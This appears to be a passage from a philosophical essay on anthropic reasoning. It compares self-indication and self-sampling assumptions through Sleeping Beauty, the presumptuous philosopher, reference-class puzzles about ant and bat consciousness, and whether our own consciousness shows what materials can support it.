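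Neal also rejects the factor of 1/*N* because it implies that the last woman alive, who is number one counting backwards, ought to conclude that few people lived before her. Brewer and colleagues accept that inference, but point out that she would know so much about past populations from other sources that a modest factor would make little difference. They discuss a similar problem in which someone born in Monaco has never learned the size of any country. Starting from a flat prior, that person would think it 75 percent likely that more people were born in Monaco than in the United States. They reply that every statistical method gives bad answers on unlucky data, but acknowledge that in ordinary statistics the unlucky data are usually hypothetical, whereas here some real person has them.

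### Sleeping Beauty

The main argument for SIA comes from a puzzle about a woman named Beauty. Experimenters put her to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again Tuesday, after erasing her memory of Monday. Each time she wakes, she can't tell which day it is. How likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads?

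To apply the rules here, we count moments in a person's life rather than whole people. Tails produces two wakings and heads produces one, so SIA gives heads a probability of 1/3. SSA gives 1/2 if the reference class is her wakings, because they all share her evidence whether the coin lands heads or tails. FIC also gives 1/2, because tails doubles the chance of existing but halves the chance of being selected.

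Many people find 1/2 natural, because Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake up and seems to have learned nothing since. The philosopher Cian Dorr argued against it by changing the story. In his version, the experimenters wake Beauty on both days however the coin lands, but if it landed heads, a bell rings an hour after she wakes on Tuesday. When she wakes, there are four possibilities (heads or tails, Monday or Tuesday), and it's hard to see why she should give any of them more than 1/4. If an hour passes without a bell, she can rule out the combination of heads and Tuesday. That leaves three equally likely possibilities, only one of which is heads, so the probability of heads is 1/3.

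SSA gives 1/3 in Dorr's version too. It gives 1/2 only if Beauty sleeps through Tuesday after heads, instead of waking to a bell. A defender of 1/2 can say that not hearing the bell is evidence in Dorr's version, because she might have heard it, whereas in the original she could not have observed anything different on waking. But that is a weak reason for ignoring evidence, because the surgical patient could not have observed anything different on waking either, and her waking was still good evidence about her surgeon.

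Neal also supports 1/3 with an argument about betting. Suppose that at each waking Beauty can bet $10 on heads at even odds. If she thinks heads has a probability of 1/2, the bet looks fair. But she wins $10 once if the coin lands heads and loses $10 twice if it lands tails, so on average she loses $5 per experiment. Carlsmith gives this argument less weight. A Beauty who thought heads had a probability of 1/2 might still refuse the bet, because she realises that on tails she would make the same decision twice. The odds a person should accept depend on their decision theory and on how much they care about their other wakings, as well as on what they believe.

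FNC has a particular difficulty with this puzzle, because its answer depends on how much the wakings can differ. If they differ in small ways, such as where a fly is sitting, two wakings give almost twice the chance that one does of someone having exactly Beauty's present experience, and her credence in heads should be close to 1/3. If there are only two possible experiences, equally likely at each waking, it should be 2/5. If the wakings are identical, it should be 1/2. Carlsmith objects that the position of a fly shouldn't affect what Beauty thinks about the coin.

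### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom's main objection to SIA is a thought experiment about two theories of the universe. One implies that there are a trillion observers, and the other a trillion trillion. The ordinary evidence so far favors neither, and physicists are about to run a cheap experiment that will settle which is true. A philosopher who accepts SIA tells them not to bother, because if we could be any of the observers on either theory, the second is already a trillion times more probable.

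The physicists run the experiment anyway, and the result favours the smaller universe by a thousand to one. Even after this result, the philosopher puts the odds at a billion to one for the larger universe. Neal notes that someone this confident would sooner believe the experimenters had cheated or made a mistake than accept almost any result against the larger universe.

Most people share Bostrom's sense that something has gone wrong. But it is difficult to reject the philosopher's conclusion and keep Beauty's 1/3. If the experimenters wake Beauty a trillion times on tails instead of twice, the reasoning that gave 1/3 puts the odds of tails at a trillion to one. Carlsmith regards the philosopher's story as the same case, with scientific theories in place of the coin. One difference is that the coin has a known chance of landing heads, while the prior for a theory of the universe is a judgement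 of plausibility. He can't see why that should matter, and on the face of it, a prior of 50 percent calls for the same arithmetic wherever it came from.

If the theories describe universes of the same size, one with many observers and the other with few, Neal thinks the theory with more observers does become more probable in proportion to their number. If the theories disagree about how large the universe is, he doubts that the thought experiment supports any clear conclusion, because thought experiments that extreme are unreliable.

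Ćirković tried to show that SIA makes a false prediction. A universe whose expansion keeps accelerating has an event horizon, a boundary beyond which nothing can ever reach us. If only observers inside the boundary count, SIA should favour universes without one, since those have room for more observers. In the late 1990s astronomers found evidence that our universe's expansion is accelerating, which counts against that prediction. But the objection depends on leaving out observers beyond the horizon, and SIA provides no reason to do that.

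### What one life shows about life elsewhere

Brewer and colleagues reject FNC because they think it makes presumptuous philosophers of its users too. Suppose there are *N* places where life could arise, which are now habitable planets rather than people. Life appears at each with probability θ, and where it appears, conscious observers follow with probability φ. Any such place then has a probability of θφε of producing Alice, and the probability that she exists somewhere is approximately

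P(Alice exists) ≈ Nθφε

Nobody knows even the rough size of θ or φ, so each gets a log-uniform prior. The range from 1 in 10 to 1 has the same probability as the range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, and so on down to some very small lower limit. The density of this prior is proportional to 1/θ, so multiplying it by a likelihood proportional to θ gives a flat distribution between almost 0 and 1. Only a thousandth of that range lies below 1 in 1,000. Alice can therefore be 99.9 percent sure, without ever having seen the sky, that life arises on more than one suitable planet in a thousand and that the Milky Way is full of it.

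FIC's sampling term removes this result. If the universe contains *M* observers in total, the probability that one of them is Alice is εM, and the probability that she is the one selected is 1/*M*. The two *M*s cancel, leaving ε for any universe with at least one observer and 0 for an empty one. Averaging over the possible values of *M* gives

P(Alice exists and is selected) = ε × (1 − (1 − θφ)^N)

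The part in brackets is the probability that at least one observer exists anywhere. With a million suitable planets, it is almost 1 if observers arise on one planet in a thousand, and still 0.63 if they arise on one in a million. FIC therefore favours the first possibility over the second by a factor of only 1.6, while FNC favours it by a factor of 1,000. Below one in a million the probability falls steeply, because the universe would then most likely have no observers. This agrees with Carter's argument that our existence is very weak evidence about how common life is. Brewer and colleagues add only that at least one observer must have been reasonably likely to appear.

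Suppose the priors for θ and φ both go down to 10^-30 and there are 10^22 suitable planets. Before considering her own existence, Alice assigns a 10 percent probability to life arising on more than one planet in a thousand. FNC raises this to 99.9 percent, while FIC raises it to 25 percent.

The same factor that lowers the figure from 99.9 percent raised the probability of a short human future from 1 percent to 91 percent. Anyone who accepts 1/*M* for other planets has to explain why they would reject 1/*N* for the future of humanity. Brewer and colleagues use the factor in both cases, while Neal uses it in neither. Neal wouldn't settle on 99.9 percent, though, because FNC requires using all the evidence, including the absence of visible aliens nearby, which he takes into account in his own estimate of how common intelligent life is.

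### Carlsmith's case for self-indication

Carlsmith concludes that SIA is better than SSA, though he finds neither attractive. He begins by arguing that SSA makes its users just as presumptuous as SIA does. Suppose both of the physicists' theories put the Earth at the exact centre of the universe, and all other observers can tell that they are not at the centre. We then know which observers we are, *n* is the same on both theories, and SIA favours neither. Under SSA, with all observers in the reference class, our share of the class is a trillion times smaller in the larger universe. A philosopher who accepts SSA would therefore tell the physicists not to bother, because the smaller universe must be the real one.

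He thinks that SSA's kind of overconfidence is also worse. Suppose God has created one person and is about to toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, nobody else will exist. If it lands tails, God will create a million more people in differently coloured jackets. Under SSA, the first person should be almost certain before the toss that the coin will land heads, because if it lands tails, they had only about a one-in-a-million chance of being the first person. By similar reasoning, a person could expect a rolling boulder to swerve because they had resolved to create a trillion people if it didn't. Ćirković defends SSA by arguing that such predictions are strange but involve no contradiction, and that our intuitions about time and causes are a poor guide. This defence shows that the predictions are possible, but it doesn't show that anyone should bet on a fair coin at a million to one.

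Another of Carlsmith's arguments, adapted from Stuart Armstrong, compares killing people with never creating them. In the first case, God creates ten people in the dark, one in a red jacket and nine in blue, and then tosses a coin. On heads he kills the nine, and on tails he kills the one. A survivor's chance of wearing red was 10 percent before the toss and is still 10 percent, because people in either colour had an even chance of surviving. In the second case, God tosses the coin first, and creates one person in red on heads or nine people in blue on tails. Each result leaves the same people as in the first case. SIA gives 10 percent in both cases. SSA gives 10 percent in the first and 50 percent in the second, because the dead count as members of the reference class and the never-created don't. Carlsmith can't see why it should matter to a survivor whether the others died an hour ago or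 never lived. The only reason on offer seems to be that the survivor might have been one of the people who died.

He concedes that SIA has serious problems. He calls the presumptuous philosopher a bad result and doesn't try to explain it away. More extreme versions are worse, because anyone can invent a theory on which hidden realms contain an unimaginable number of people with exactly our experiences, and they can add people faster than we can reasonably lower the theory's prior. In the limit, SIA makes it certain that the universe is infinite, as long as this had any prior probability at all. SSA has the opposite problem. Someone who knows that they belong to some finite group has to rule out an infinite universe, because their group would be a vanishing fraction of it.

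Certainty that the universe is infinite is a bigger problem because SIA then doesn't help to decide what kind of infinite universe it is. Suppose that everyone in one infinite world has a red jacket, and only one person in a million does in another. Infinitely many people have red jackets in both, so *n* no longer distinguishes them. SSA has similar trouble, since it has to divide one infinite number by another. Comparing how densely people with red jackets are spread through space might help, but then just moving people around could change the answer.

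Carlsmith would welcome a better theory, but he isn't optimistic about finding one. Any theory that gives Beauty 1/3 has to favour tails because it contains more wakings, and increasing the number of wakings is enough to lead to the presumptuous philosopher's conclusion. He also doubts that SIA is as reassuring about the human future as it first appears. We see no sign of civilisations that have spread across the galaxy, so some step between lifeless matter and such a civilisation must be very hard to pass. If that step comes after our stage rather than before it, many more planets reach our stage and there are far more people in our position. SIA therefore favours a later step, which is a poor outlook for humanity because we would still have to pass it. Carlsmith doesn't rely on this argument, because it requires us to say which of two universes has more people like us, and he knows of no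 satisfactory way to do that in an infinite universe.

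## Does being self-aware narrow the group I should compare myself with?

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), people reason as if they were random members of their reference class, but the assumption doesn't specify who belongs to that class. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. For example, if insects have experiences and belong in the class, a random member is extraordinarily unlikely to be human. Someone who finds that they are human might therefore conclude that insects don't have experiences, or that insects were never in the class because no insect can wonder why it is an insect.

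### Ants, bats and presidents

Ants make up 15 to 20 percent of the total weight of land animals, far more than all vertebrates combined, and a suburban garden can hold as many ants as a city holds people. Standish (2008) starts from these figures in *Ants are not Conscious* and says that a naive application of anthropic reasoning implies ants can't be conscious, because if they were, we should expect to be ants.

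Standish then raises an objection. He is Australian, and China has about 50 times as many people as Australia. The same reasoning seems to show that Chinese people aren't conscious, which is absurd. He replies that only about a fifth of the world's people are Chinese, so it isn't surprising to be someone else. It isn't surprising to come from a mid-sized country either, because there are so many of these countries. When he wrote, China and India together had about 2.4 billion people, and the countries with between 10 million and 100 million people had 2.1 billion in total.

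Likelihoods provide a simpler answer. If Chinese people weren't conscious, the class would be a fifth smaller, and being Australian would be 1.25 times as probable. A ratio that small doesn't outweigh our reasons to think Chinese people are conscious. The ratio is far larger for insects. In *An argument that insects are not conscious*, the philosopher Alexander Pruss (2017) counts at least a billion insects for every human, so being human would be about a billion times as probable if insects felt nothing.

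Standish doesn't rely on a count like this, because ants are a whole family of species and humans are only one. He asks instead how much a randomly chosen conscious animal should expect to weigh. By a biological rule called Damuth's law, a species' population density is inversely proportional to the 3/4 power of its body mass *m*. There are also more species of small animals than of large ones. A study of grassland insects had found that the number of species of a given size, S(m), is proportional to the square root of the number of individuals of that size, P(m). Combining the two gives

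P(m) ∝ S(m) × m^(−3/4) ∝ P(m)^(1/2) × m^(−3/4)

and solving for P(m) gives

P(m) ∝ m^(−3/2)

If the lightest conscious animal has mass *m₀*, the probability that a random conscious animal weighs more than 10 kilograms, as Standish does, is √(*m₀* / 10 kg).

| Lightest conscious animal | Probability of weighing over 10 kg | Standish's confidence that this is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nematode worm, about a microgram | 1 in 100,000 | 99.7% |
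| Ant, about a tenth of a milligram | 1 in 10,000 | 99% |
| Pygmy shrew, 2 grams | 1 in 71 | about 90% |

Standish doesn't count 90 percent as statistically significant, so he doesn't rule out that all mammals are conscious.

The last column is hard to defend. To calculate it, Standish needed the overall probability that a conscious being weighs more than 10 kilograms, without assuming which animals are conscious. He didn't know this probability, so he used a rule from the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, under which we can be 95 percent confident that we aren't among the heaviest 5 percent of conscious beings. But someone who starts out almost certain that ants are conscious should also be almost certain that nearly all conscious beings are tiny, and has no reason to accept Gott's rule.

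Comparing two definite hypotheses is safer. A human's weight is 141 times as probable if consciousness stops at two grams as if it extends down to ants. Someone who started out thinking these equally likely should now give ants a probability of 0.7 percent, but someone who started out 99 percent sure about ants should still give them 41 percent. These figures still assume that a pattern found among grassland insects holds for all animals.

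The argument also has a version about bats. The philosopher Thomas Nagel asked what it is like to be a bat, taking for granted that it is like something. Suppose ten billion bats have been alive at any time in the past 50 million years, and a generation lasts five years. Then about 100 quadrillion bats have lived, or a million for every human who ever has. Being human is therefore a million times as probable if bats have no experiences, since I could not then have found myself to be a bat. But a bat's brain is built much like other mammals' brains, and it would be strange if experience were present in ours and absent from theirs. Someone who for this reason began with odds of a million to one in favour of bat experience would end up at even odds after applying the argument.

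A president could apply the same reasoning to people. If all eight billion people are conscious, she was very unlikely to turn out to be the most powerful of them, but if only she is conscious, she was certain to. She might conclude that nobody else feels anything and run the country purely for her own benefit.

Her mistake is in how she sets her prior. Suppose she begins with a 1 percent probability that only one human being is conscious. Before considering who she is, she has no reason to think that this person is the president rather than a plumber in Lima, so she should divide the 1 percent equally among eight billion people. Learning that she is the president then favours "only the president is conscious" over "everyone is conscious" by a factor of eight billion, which cancels the division and returns her to 1 percent. This defence works less well for bats. Humans have language and unusually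 large brains, and someone could think that these matter for consciousness without first knowing that they themselves were human. "Only humans are conscious" therefore doesn't have to get the same prior as "only bats are conscious".

### Could a bat have asked the question?

Most people who reject these arguments say that only a being capable of introspection can ask why it isn't a bat, so bats were never in the reference class, and the fact that the person asking is human shows nothing about what bats feel. On this view, the class contains only self-aware beings, while the conclusion was about awareness of any kind. Standish anticipates this reply. He chose the widest class, all conscious observers, but says readers may take his paper to be about who belongs in the class rather than about consciousness. On that reading, he has shown only that ants don't belong in the class, and they may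 still feel something.

We can't narrow the group just because a bat couldn't have asked the question. The surgical patient's waking was evidence about who had operated, even though she couldn't have asked anything if she had died, because her chance of waking depended on the surgeon. But the chance that some human being would exist and ask about bats seems to be the same whether or not bats have experiences. Using the wide class gives a different answer only because it adds the assumption that the person asking might have been a bat.

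Leaving out those who can't ask doesn't always change the answer. Suppose a coin toss assigns a thousand people to rooms. Heads puts one person in a green room and 999 in red rooms, and tails does the reverse. Experimenters then choose 999 people at random and give them a drug that stops them from wondering about the coin. The one person who can still wonder finds that her room is green. This favours tails by a factor of 999, whether she compares herself with all thousand people or only with those who can wonder, because who got the drug didn't depend on room colour. With bats, the ability to ask is tied to being human, so leaving out those who lack it removes the whole effect. There is also less reason to include bats, because any of the drugged people could easily have been the one who could still wonder, but it is much less clear in what sense a human could have been a bat.

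Someone who uses the self-indication assumption (SIA) doesn't need the introspection reply. SIA counts only the observers who share the reasoner's evidence, and there are just as many humans whether or not bats feel anything. Neal made the related point that when SSA and SIA are used together, the number of observers in the reference class cancels out, as long as the class includes everyone who could have observed what the reasoner did.

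Physicists have had a similar dispute about imaginary inhabitants of Jupiter. Suppose biochemists calculate a 50 percent chance that a trillion intelligent beings are floating in Jupiter's atmosphere. If we compare ourselves with all intelligent observers, the fact that we are human counts against the existence of these beings by a factor of more than a hundred, even before anyone looks for them. Hartle and Srednicki (2007), in *Are We Typical?*, thought it a mistake to reject a theory merely because it would make humans atypical. They noted that we already know humans are atypical of many classes, such as all compact objects weighing between 10 and 100 kilograms.

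Other physicists proposed different replies. *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (2017) recommends comparing ourselves only with observers who share our data, which include the fact that we don't live on Jupiter. *Prediction and explanation in the multiverse* (2007) uses SIA, while acknowledging that it is controversial. *Typicality Defended* (2007) accepts the low likelihood but points out that a high enough prior can outweigh it. The introspection reply doesn't work here, because the creatures on Jupiter could ask the question as well as we can, so someone who uses it to deal with bats still needs another answer for Jupiter.

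### Should the group be even smaller?

If beings who can't pose the question are excluded from the class, perhaps everyone who never does pose it should be excluded too. Pruss asks whether it is ad hoc to limit the class to intelligent observers, and whether someone who does so should limit it further. The class might shrink to people who actually use anthropic reasoning, and the Doomsday argument would then apply to them. Suppose someone is the 100,000th person ever to reason this way. That position is 1,000 times as likely if only 200,000 people ever do so as if 200 million do. That person should therefore expect people to stop using anthropic reasoning soon, however long humanity lasts.

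This is meant to make the introspection reply look arbitrary. The prediction isn't absurd, since philosophical fashions do pass, but a person's interest in a subject seems a poor reason to expect the subject to decline. A defender can answer that the reply was about ability rather than habit. Most people who have never heard of anthropic reasoning could follow it if someone explained it to them, and no ant could. That difference is real, but ability comes in degrees. Standish notes that it is unclear whether a class of introspective beings would include all humans, or whether it would include some other species.

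Pruss doesn't think the insect argument is a good one. In *animal consciousness*, Pruss (2012) was inclined to treat an earlier version, about mammals, as a joke or as a challenge to work out how anthropic arguments function. One of his readers objected that being human might be a rare event, and that rare events don't refute the existence of common ones. That is true, but a rare event can still be evidence for a hypothesis under which it wouldn't have been rare. The objector needs a reason to think that being human isn't such evidence.

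### Observer-moments

Nick Bostrom tried to set limits on the class in *Observation Selection Theory*, a chapter of his 2002 book. He first replaced observers with observer-moments, which are brief stretches of an observer's life. Under his revised rule, people should reason as if their present observer-moment were a random sample from all the observer-moments in its reference class. Suppose the only observer who ever exists has severe amnesia. He spends two hours in one room and then an hour in another, and he can't tell which room he is in. Two thirds of his moments are in the first room, so he should be two thirds sure that he is there.

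With observer-moments, a person can belong to different reference classes at different times. In one of Bostrom's examples, a machine tosses a fair coin. Heads creates one person with a black beard and one with a white beard, and tails creates only the one with a black beard. Whoever is created spends an hour in the dark and then an hour with the lights on and a mirror. A man sees that his beard is black. If all the moments belong to one class, moments of knowing one's beard is black make up a quarter of the class on heads and half on tails, so he should give heads a probability of 1/3. If his class contains only moments of knowing one's beard is black, they make up the whole class on either outcome, so he should stay at 1/2.

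The first answer follows the pattern of the Doomsday argument, because it favours the outcome with fewer people. Bostrom claims only that the second answer is permissible, not that it is compulsory. The man has gained one piece of indexical information but lost another, that he is ignorant about his beard. He therefore doesn't have to treat his earlier moments as comparable to his present one.

Bostrom rejects the simplest option, a minimal class that counts only moments that feel exactly the same from the inside. In a very large universe, the astronomers' reading of 2.7 degrees could then not favour one temperature over another. In his smaller example, one theory implies that three rooms hold two people with black beards and one with a white beard, and another implies the reverse. All three know the colour of their own beard. Someone with a black beard ought to favour the first theory by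 two to one. But if he compares himself only with people who have exactly his experience, everyone in the class has a black beard on both theories, and he learns nothing. The class must therefore include some observers who can tell themselves apart from him.

Bostrom leaves much of the choice of reference class open. He thinks that people who reject SSA's strange predictions about untossed coins should also avoid putting every observer-moment in one class. Within such limits, he asks only that arbitrary differences not count, and he suspects that the choice will always be partly subjective, as he thinks the choice of priors is.

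Bostrom suggests one way to narrow the group, which is to choose the rule expected to be right for the largest share of the observer-moments that apply it. This would give a reason for leaving ants out, because an ant applies no rule and so can't be right or wrong. But it is hard to say when two observers are following the same rule. Bostrom also points out that calculating how often a rule is right requires probabilities, which depend on the rule.

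We can also test the ant argument with observer-moments. Suppose someone lives for 80 years, is awake for about 450,000 hours and spends one of those hours wondering why they exist. If the class is all moments of experience, finding themselves in that hour is hundreds of thousands of times as probable if they feel nothing during the rest of their life. They know they do feel things, because they remember toothaches and dinners. A defender of the argument can say that these memories outweigh the ratio, and that we have no such memories of being ants. But it is more natural to say that the hour of wondering was never evidence against feeling things at other times, because people can only wonder about their existence while they are wondering.

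### Counting some minds for more

Another possibility is to keep ants in the class but give them less weight. Bostrom suggests that an observer who has twice as much experience in an hour as another might have twice as many observer-moments. He also wonders whether clearer or more intense moments should count for more. Someone who often thinks clearly about selection effects might take this as private evidence that they do.

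*An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* (2017) proposes sampling from the total amount of consciousness instead of from individuals. Human consciousness would then be more typical than mouse consciousness if there were more of it in total, even if mice outnumbered humans. *Probabilities Don't Matter* and *Mindless Sensationalism* use a similar idea to explain why we find ourselves to be humans and not insects. On this view, ants can be conscious even though we find ourselves to be human, because human experience may have most of the weight in the sampling.

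On Pruss's count, each human would have to count as much as a billion insects just to make being human as likely as being an insect. Nobody has an independent way to measure such weights, and choosing them to make us look typical would be circular. *Probabilities Don't Matter* warns against treating our being human as evidence for such weights, because the probability of a particular perception depends on how the total weight is fixed under each hypothesis. The weights could also differ among humans. *Mindless Sensationalism* considers whether a person might infer that they have more consciousness than most other people. It says the statistical evidence for this is much weaker than in the comparison with ants, if there is any, and cautions against drawing unpleasant conclusions from it.

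### Alice from Wales

Brewer and colleagues argue that people can stop worrying about the reference class as long as it is large enough. They apply full indexical conditioning (FIC) to a case much like that of the person born in Monaco. Alice was born in Wales, has never learned any country's population, and wonders how Wales compares with the United States. Each Welsh person has a tiny probability ε of being exactly Alice, so

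P(Alice exists and is selected) = (N_Wales × ε) × 1 / (N_Wales + N_USA)

Apart from the constant ε, this is the Welsh share of the two countries' combined population. If Alice starts with a flat prior over that share, she ends up 75 percent sure that Wales is the larger country, the same figure as for Monaco.

Now suppose she treats herself as drawn from the whole United Kingdom and North America. The denominator is bigger, and the answer seems to have changed. But the Welsh share of any larger group can be split in two:

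Welsh share of the total = UK share of the total × Welsh share of the UK

Some made-up numbers show why this helps. Suppose Wales has either 5 percent or 10 percent of the UK's people, and the UK has 1 percent of the world's people in either case. The table leaves out ε, which is the same throughout.

| Alice's reference class | Likelihood if Wales is 5% of the UK | Likelihood if Wales is 10% of the UK | Ratio |
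|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the world | 0.05% | 0.1% | 2 |
| Everyone in the UK | 5% | 10% | 2 |
| Everyone in Wales | 100% | 100% | 1 |

The first two classes support the same conclusion, and the third is too small for the question. If Alice shrinks the class to herself alone, the denominator disappears and FIC becomes Neal's rule, which favors large populations. Brewer and colleagues therefore require the class to be at least as large as the group the question is about. They argue for this informally and leave a full theory of reference classes to later work.

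They treat predictions about the future in the same way. Alice can estimate how many members of *Homo sapiens* there will ever be, or how many members of the whole genus *Homo*. Her birth rank is higher in the genus, so she should expect a larger total for the genus than for the species. By the same logic, someone can expect a small number of anthropic reasoners and a large number of humans without deciding which class is the right one.

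Brewer and colleagues say that we can reason about life in the universe without knowing whether dogs or ants are conscious. But they think being a conscious human is weak evidence that humans make up a large proportion of the conscious population. Solipsism, the view that only oneself is conscious, fits this evidence best. With a flat prior, the effect is as modest as it was for Wales, and the probability that humans are the majority rises from 50 to 75 percent. But the evidence still favors the hypothesis that only humans are conscious over the hypothesis that one in a million conscious beings is human by a factor of a million.

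The choice of class seems to matter here even when the class is large. Suppose we know there are a million bats for every human and want to know only whether bats are conscious. If we treat Alice as a random conscious being, her chance of being human is about one in a million if bats are conscious and 1 if they aren't. If we treat her as a random member of the group of all humans and bats, conscious or not, her chance is about one in a million either way. Both classes include every conscious being, but Alice's being human favors the hypothesis that bats aren't conscious by a factor of about a million if we use the first class, and favors neither hypothesis if we use the second.

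The Welsh example worked because the UK's share of the world was the same on both hypotheses. Here, if bats are conscious, the conscious share of the animals is larger and the human share of conscious beings is smaller by the same factor, so the product of the two shares doesn't change. A supporter of the bat argument could insist that Alice must be drawn from conscious beings, since nothing else has a point of view. But Brewer and colleagues say that reference classes don't have to be connected with consciousness. They describe a selection among the memory states that the universe produces, and bats have memories whether or not they feel anything.

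### Are observers special at all?

Brewer and colleagues add that someone could study a single rock and draw conclusions about whatever group of rocks it represents. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, goes further and argues that there is nothing distinctive about reasoning from being an observer. In an example he takes from John Leslie, three people receive emeralds in one century and 5,000 receive them several centuries later. Someone who has an emerald but doesn't know the date should be 99.94 percent sure they live in the later century. Burock replaces the people with green balls, three from one group and 5,000 from another, and argues that someone holding one should be just as sure it came from the larger group. He concludes that SSA is a special case of a general rule for objects that reach us in some unknown way.

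He blames most anthropic puzzles on missing information about how the selection was made. Suppose one box holds a single marble and another holds a hundred. If somebody picks a box at random and shows us a marble from it, the marble is equally likely to have come from either box. If they pick at random from all 101 marbles, the odds are a hundred to one in favour of the fuller box.

Garisto (2020), in *How to Select Observers*, draws a similar distinction using prisoners and urns. A prison has one block of two cells and another of six, all occupied, and a prisoner learns that he is in cell number 2 of his block. Each block has one such cell, so he should give each block a probability of 50 percent. But if someone picks at random between an urn with two numbered balls and an urn with six, and then draws ball number 2, the probability that they picked the smaller urn is 75 percent. Garisto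 thinks much of the disagreement about observers comes from failing to say which kind of selection is involved. Unlike Burock, he allows that observers may be a special case, because they can select themselves.

Burock applies his point to the presumptuous philosopher, who favours the theory with more observers. He thinks that observing oneself can't favour either theory, because the universe was already settled and the observation is guaranteed whichever theory is true. This isn't convincing, because the identity of the patient's surgeon was also settled before she woke up, and waking was still evidence about it. His point about properties is more convincing. Someone who knows in advance that they will wake in a red jacket learns nothing from seeing it, but they may learn something if they knew only that they would have a jacket. Similarly, being human is evidence about bats only if the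 person might have turned out to be something else.

Burock also thinks that limiting the class to beings who reason, or who understand anthropic arguments, doesn't remove the difficulty, because we would still have to define reasoning or understanding. He presents a dilemma. If an observer is defined by private experience, nobody can identify other people's observer-moments to count them, and no physical theory gives their probability. If an observer is anything that updates a model of itself from its senses, we can count observers, but the class includes car navigation systems and most living things. Azhar and Linnemann (2025), in *Rethinking the Anthropic Principle*, also find that the phrase "our presence as observers" has no single interpretation.

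The first half of the dilemma is too strict. We can't inspect other people's toothaches, but we often count the people who have them, and the counts are useful. Burock also argues that observer-moments nobody can tell apart should count as one. An urn with a thousand identical white marbles and one black marble is a counterexample, since a random draw will almost certainly be white.

The second half is more persuasive. Burock imagines a robot switched on in an unfamiliar library, like the amnesiac lost at Stanford. It finds a map marked "You are here", stores its position and navigates its way out. It has used indexical information, and nothing in the story requires it to have experiences. The robot still faces the reference class problem. If a coin toss had decided whether to switch on one such robot or a thousand, each robot would need some rule for working out how the coin had landed.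 But it could apply that rule by counting the robots in its position. If this is what a reference class is for, whether ants belong in the class doesn't depend on whether they feel anything, and a person's being human is no evidence about whether they do.

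## Does my being conscious show what else is conscious?

Evolution favours whatever produces useful behaviour, so it didn't select the living cells in our brains for their power to support consciousness. Yet we are conscious, in the basic sense of having experiences. If only a few materials allowed this, it would be remarkable luck that our ancestors happened to grow one of them. So perhaps most materials would support consciousness if they had the right organisation.

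*Anthropic bias and the basis of consciousness* (2020), a post on the blog Vacchablogga, sets out an argument for functionalism and explains why its author gave it up. Functionalism here means the view that anything organised like a human brain is conscious, whether it is made of grey matter or silicon. Suppose someone picked a material at random, gave it the organisation of a brain and found that the result was conscious. If only 1 percent of materials could support consciousness, the chance of picking one that did would have been only 1 percent, so the finding would favour the view that most materials work. The argument treats our own brains as a random pick of this kind.

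The author now thinks this is a mistake. However few materials support consciousness, every conscious observer will find that their own material does. The post compares this to an argument about planets, adapted from Bostrom. If someone picked a planet at random and found it habitable, this would suggest that most planets are habitable, but Earth's being habitable doesn't, because nobody could have found themselves living on a planet that wasn't. The author still accepts functionalism because another argument for it probably works, but is a little less confident in it than before.

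### Could an observer have lacked consciousness?

A numerical example shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose the universe contains a thousand equally numerous species with brain-like organisation, each in a different material. On one hypothesis, 900 of the materials support consciousness, and on the other, only ten do. Someone then finds that they themselves are conscious.

| How they weigh the evidence | If 900 materials work | If 10 materials work | Ratio |
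|---|---|---|---|
| SSA: a random conscious being is conscious | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SSA: a random member of all the species is conscious | 0.9 | 0.01 | 90 |
| SSA: a random member of all the species *believes* they are conscious | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SIA: number of conscious species | 900 | 10 | 90 |

The result is the same if they also know that they have a brain made of cells. In the first row, if 900 materials work, cells have a 90 percent chance of being among them, and a random conscious being has a one in 900 chance of having that kind of brain. If ten materials work, those chances are 1 percent and one in ten. Multiplying the two chances gives one in a thousand in both cases, so the ratio is still 1.

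The third row comes from a point near the end of the Vacchablogga post. An unconscious computer organised exactly like a person's brain would believe it was conscious, because the person believes this and a computer without the belief would be organised differently. The belief is therefore no evidence about materials, even if unconscious systems count as observers. Someone with a toothache seems right to say that they have the pain itself to go on, and not just a belief about it, but the computer would say the same.

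Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, found a similar split between the rules when they asked whether intelligence evolves easily. On their "hard" hypothesis, it evolves on only one in 10^1000 of the planets that have life. Under SSA, with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, our own evolution doesn't count against this hypothesis as long as such beings exist somewhere. Under SIA, it counts against the hypothesis by a factor of 10^1000. Even if all other evidence favoured the hard hypothesis by a trillion trillion to one, someone using SIA should happily bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it was false. SIA would also make the argument about materials work, but anyone who uses it for that has to accept bets like this one.

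SSA does allow conclusions about features that observers could have lacked. Shulman and Bostrom's example is echolocation. Suppose it exists on either 1 percent or all of the planets with observers like us. Finding it on Earth favours the second possibility by a factor of 100, because people would have been here to look for it even if it hadn't evolved. So we need to know whether consciousness is like habitability, which every observer's planet must have, or like echolocation.

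We could avoid the problem if we had more than one case. In *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle*, Bostrom says his survey of alien species would be informative if all of them reported living on Earth-like planets, because this would suggest that intelligent life seldom evolves on other kinds of planets. Similarly, we would learn a lot about which materials consciousness requires if we surveyed conscious species and found that they had very different bodies. But we would first have to know which species were conscious, and an unconscious species organised as we are would also say it was conscious.

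### The Copernican principle of consciousness

In *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) defend a conclusion about aliens that resembles the abandoned conclusion about materials. They call a being behaviourally sophisticated if it is capable of complex goal-seeking, communication and cooperation. These terms describe only patterns of behaviour, as when biologists write about the goals of bacteria, so a being could meet the definition without having experiences. In their example, aliens avoid dangers well in advance, coordinate at a distance using flexible signals, fly spacecraft at least as good as ours, and build devices that extract food and store it for others.

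Schwitzgebel and Pober assume that such species evolve at least a thousand times in the observable universe, or about once per billion galaxies. In *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, Pober and Schwitzgebel cite a survey in which scientists' median estimate was more than one technological civilisation per galaxy over the galaxy's lifetime. Nobody has detected one beyond Earth, so these estimates rest on indirect reasoning. The species would probably differ from us chemically. Biochemists have found thousands of sets of amino acids that might serve about as well as the twenty that life on Earth uses. Living things might also use silicon in many of their molecules where sulphuric acid takes the place of water.

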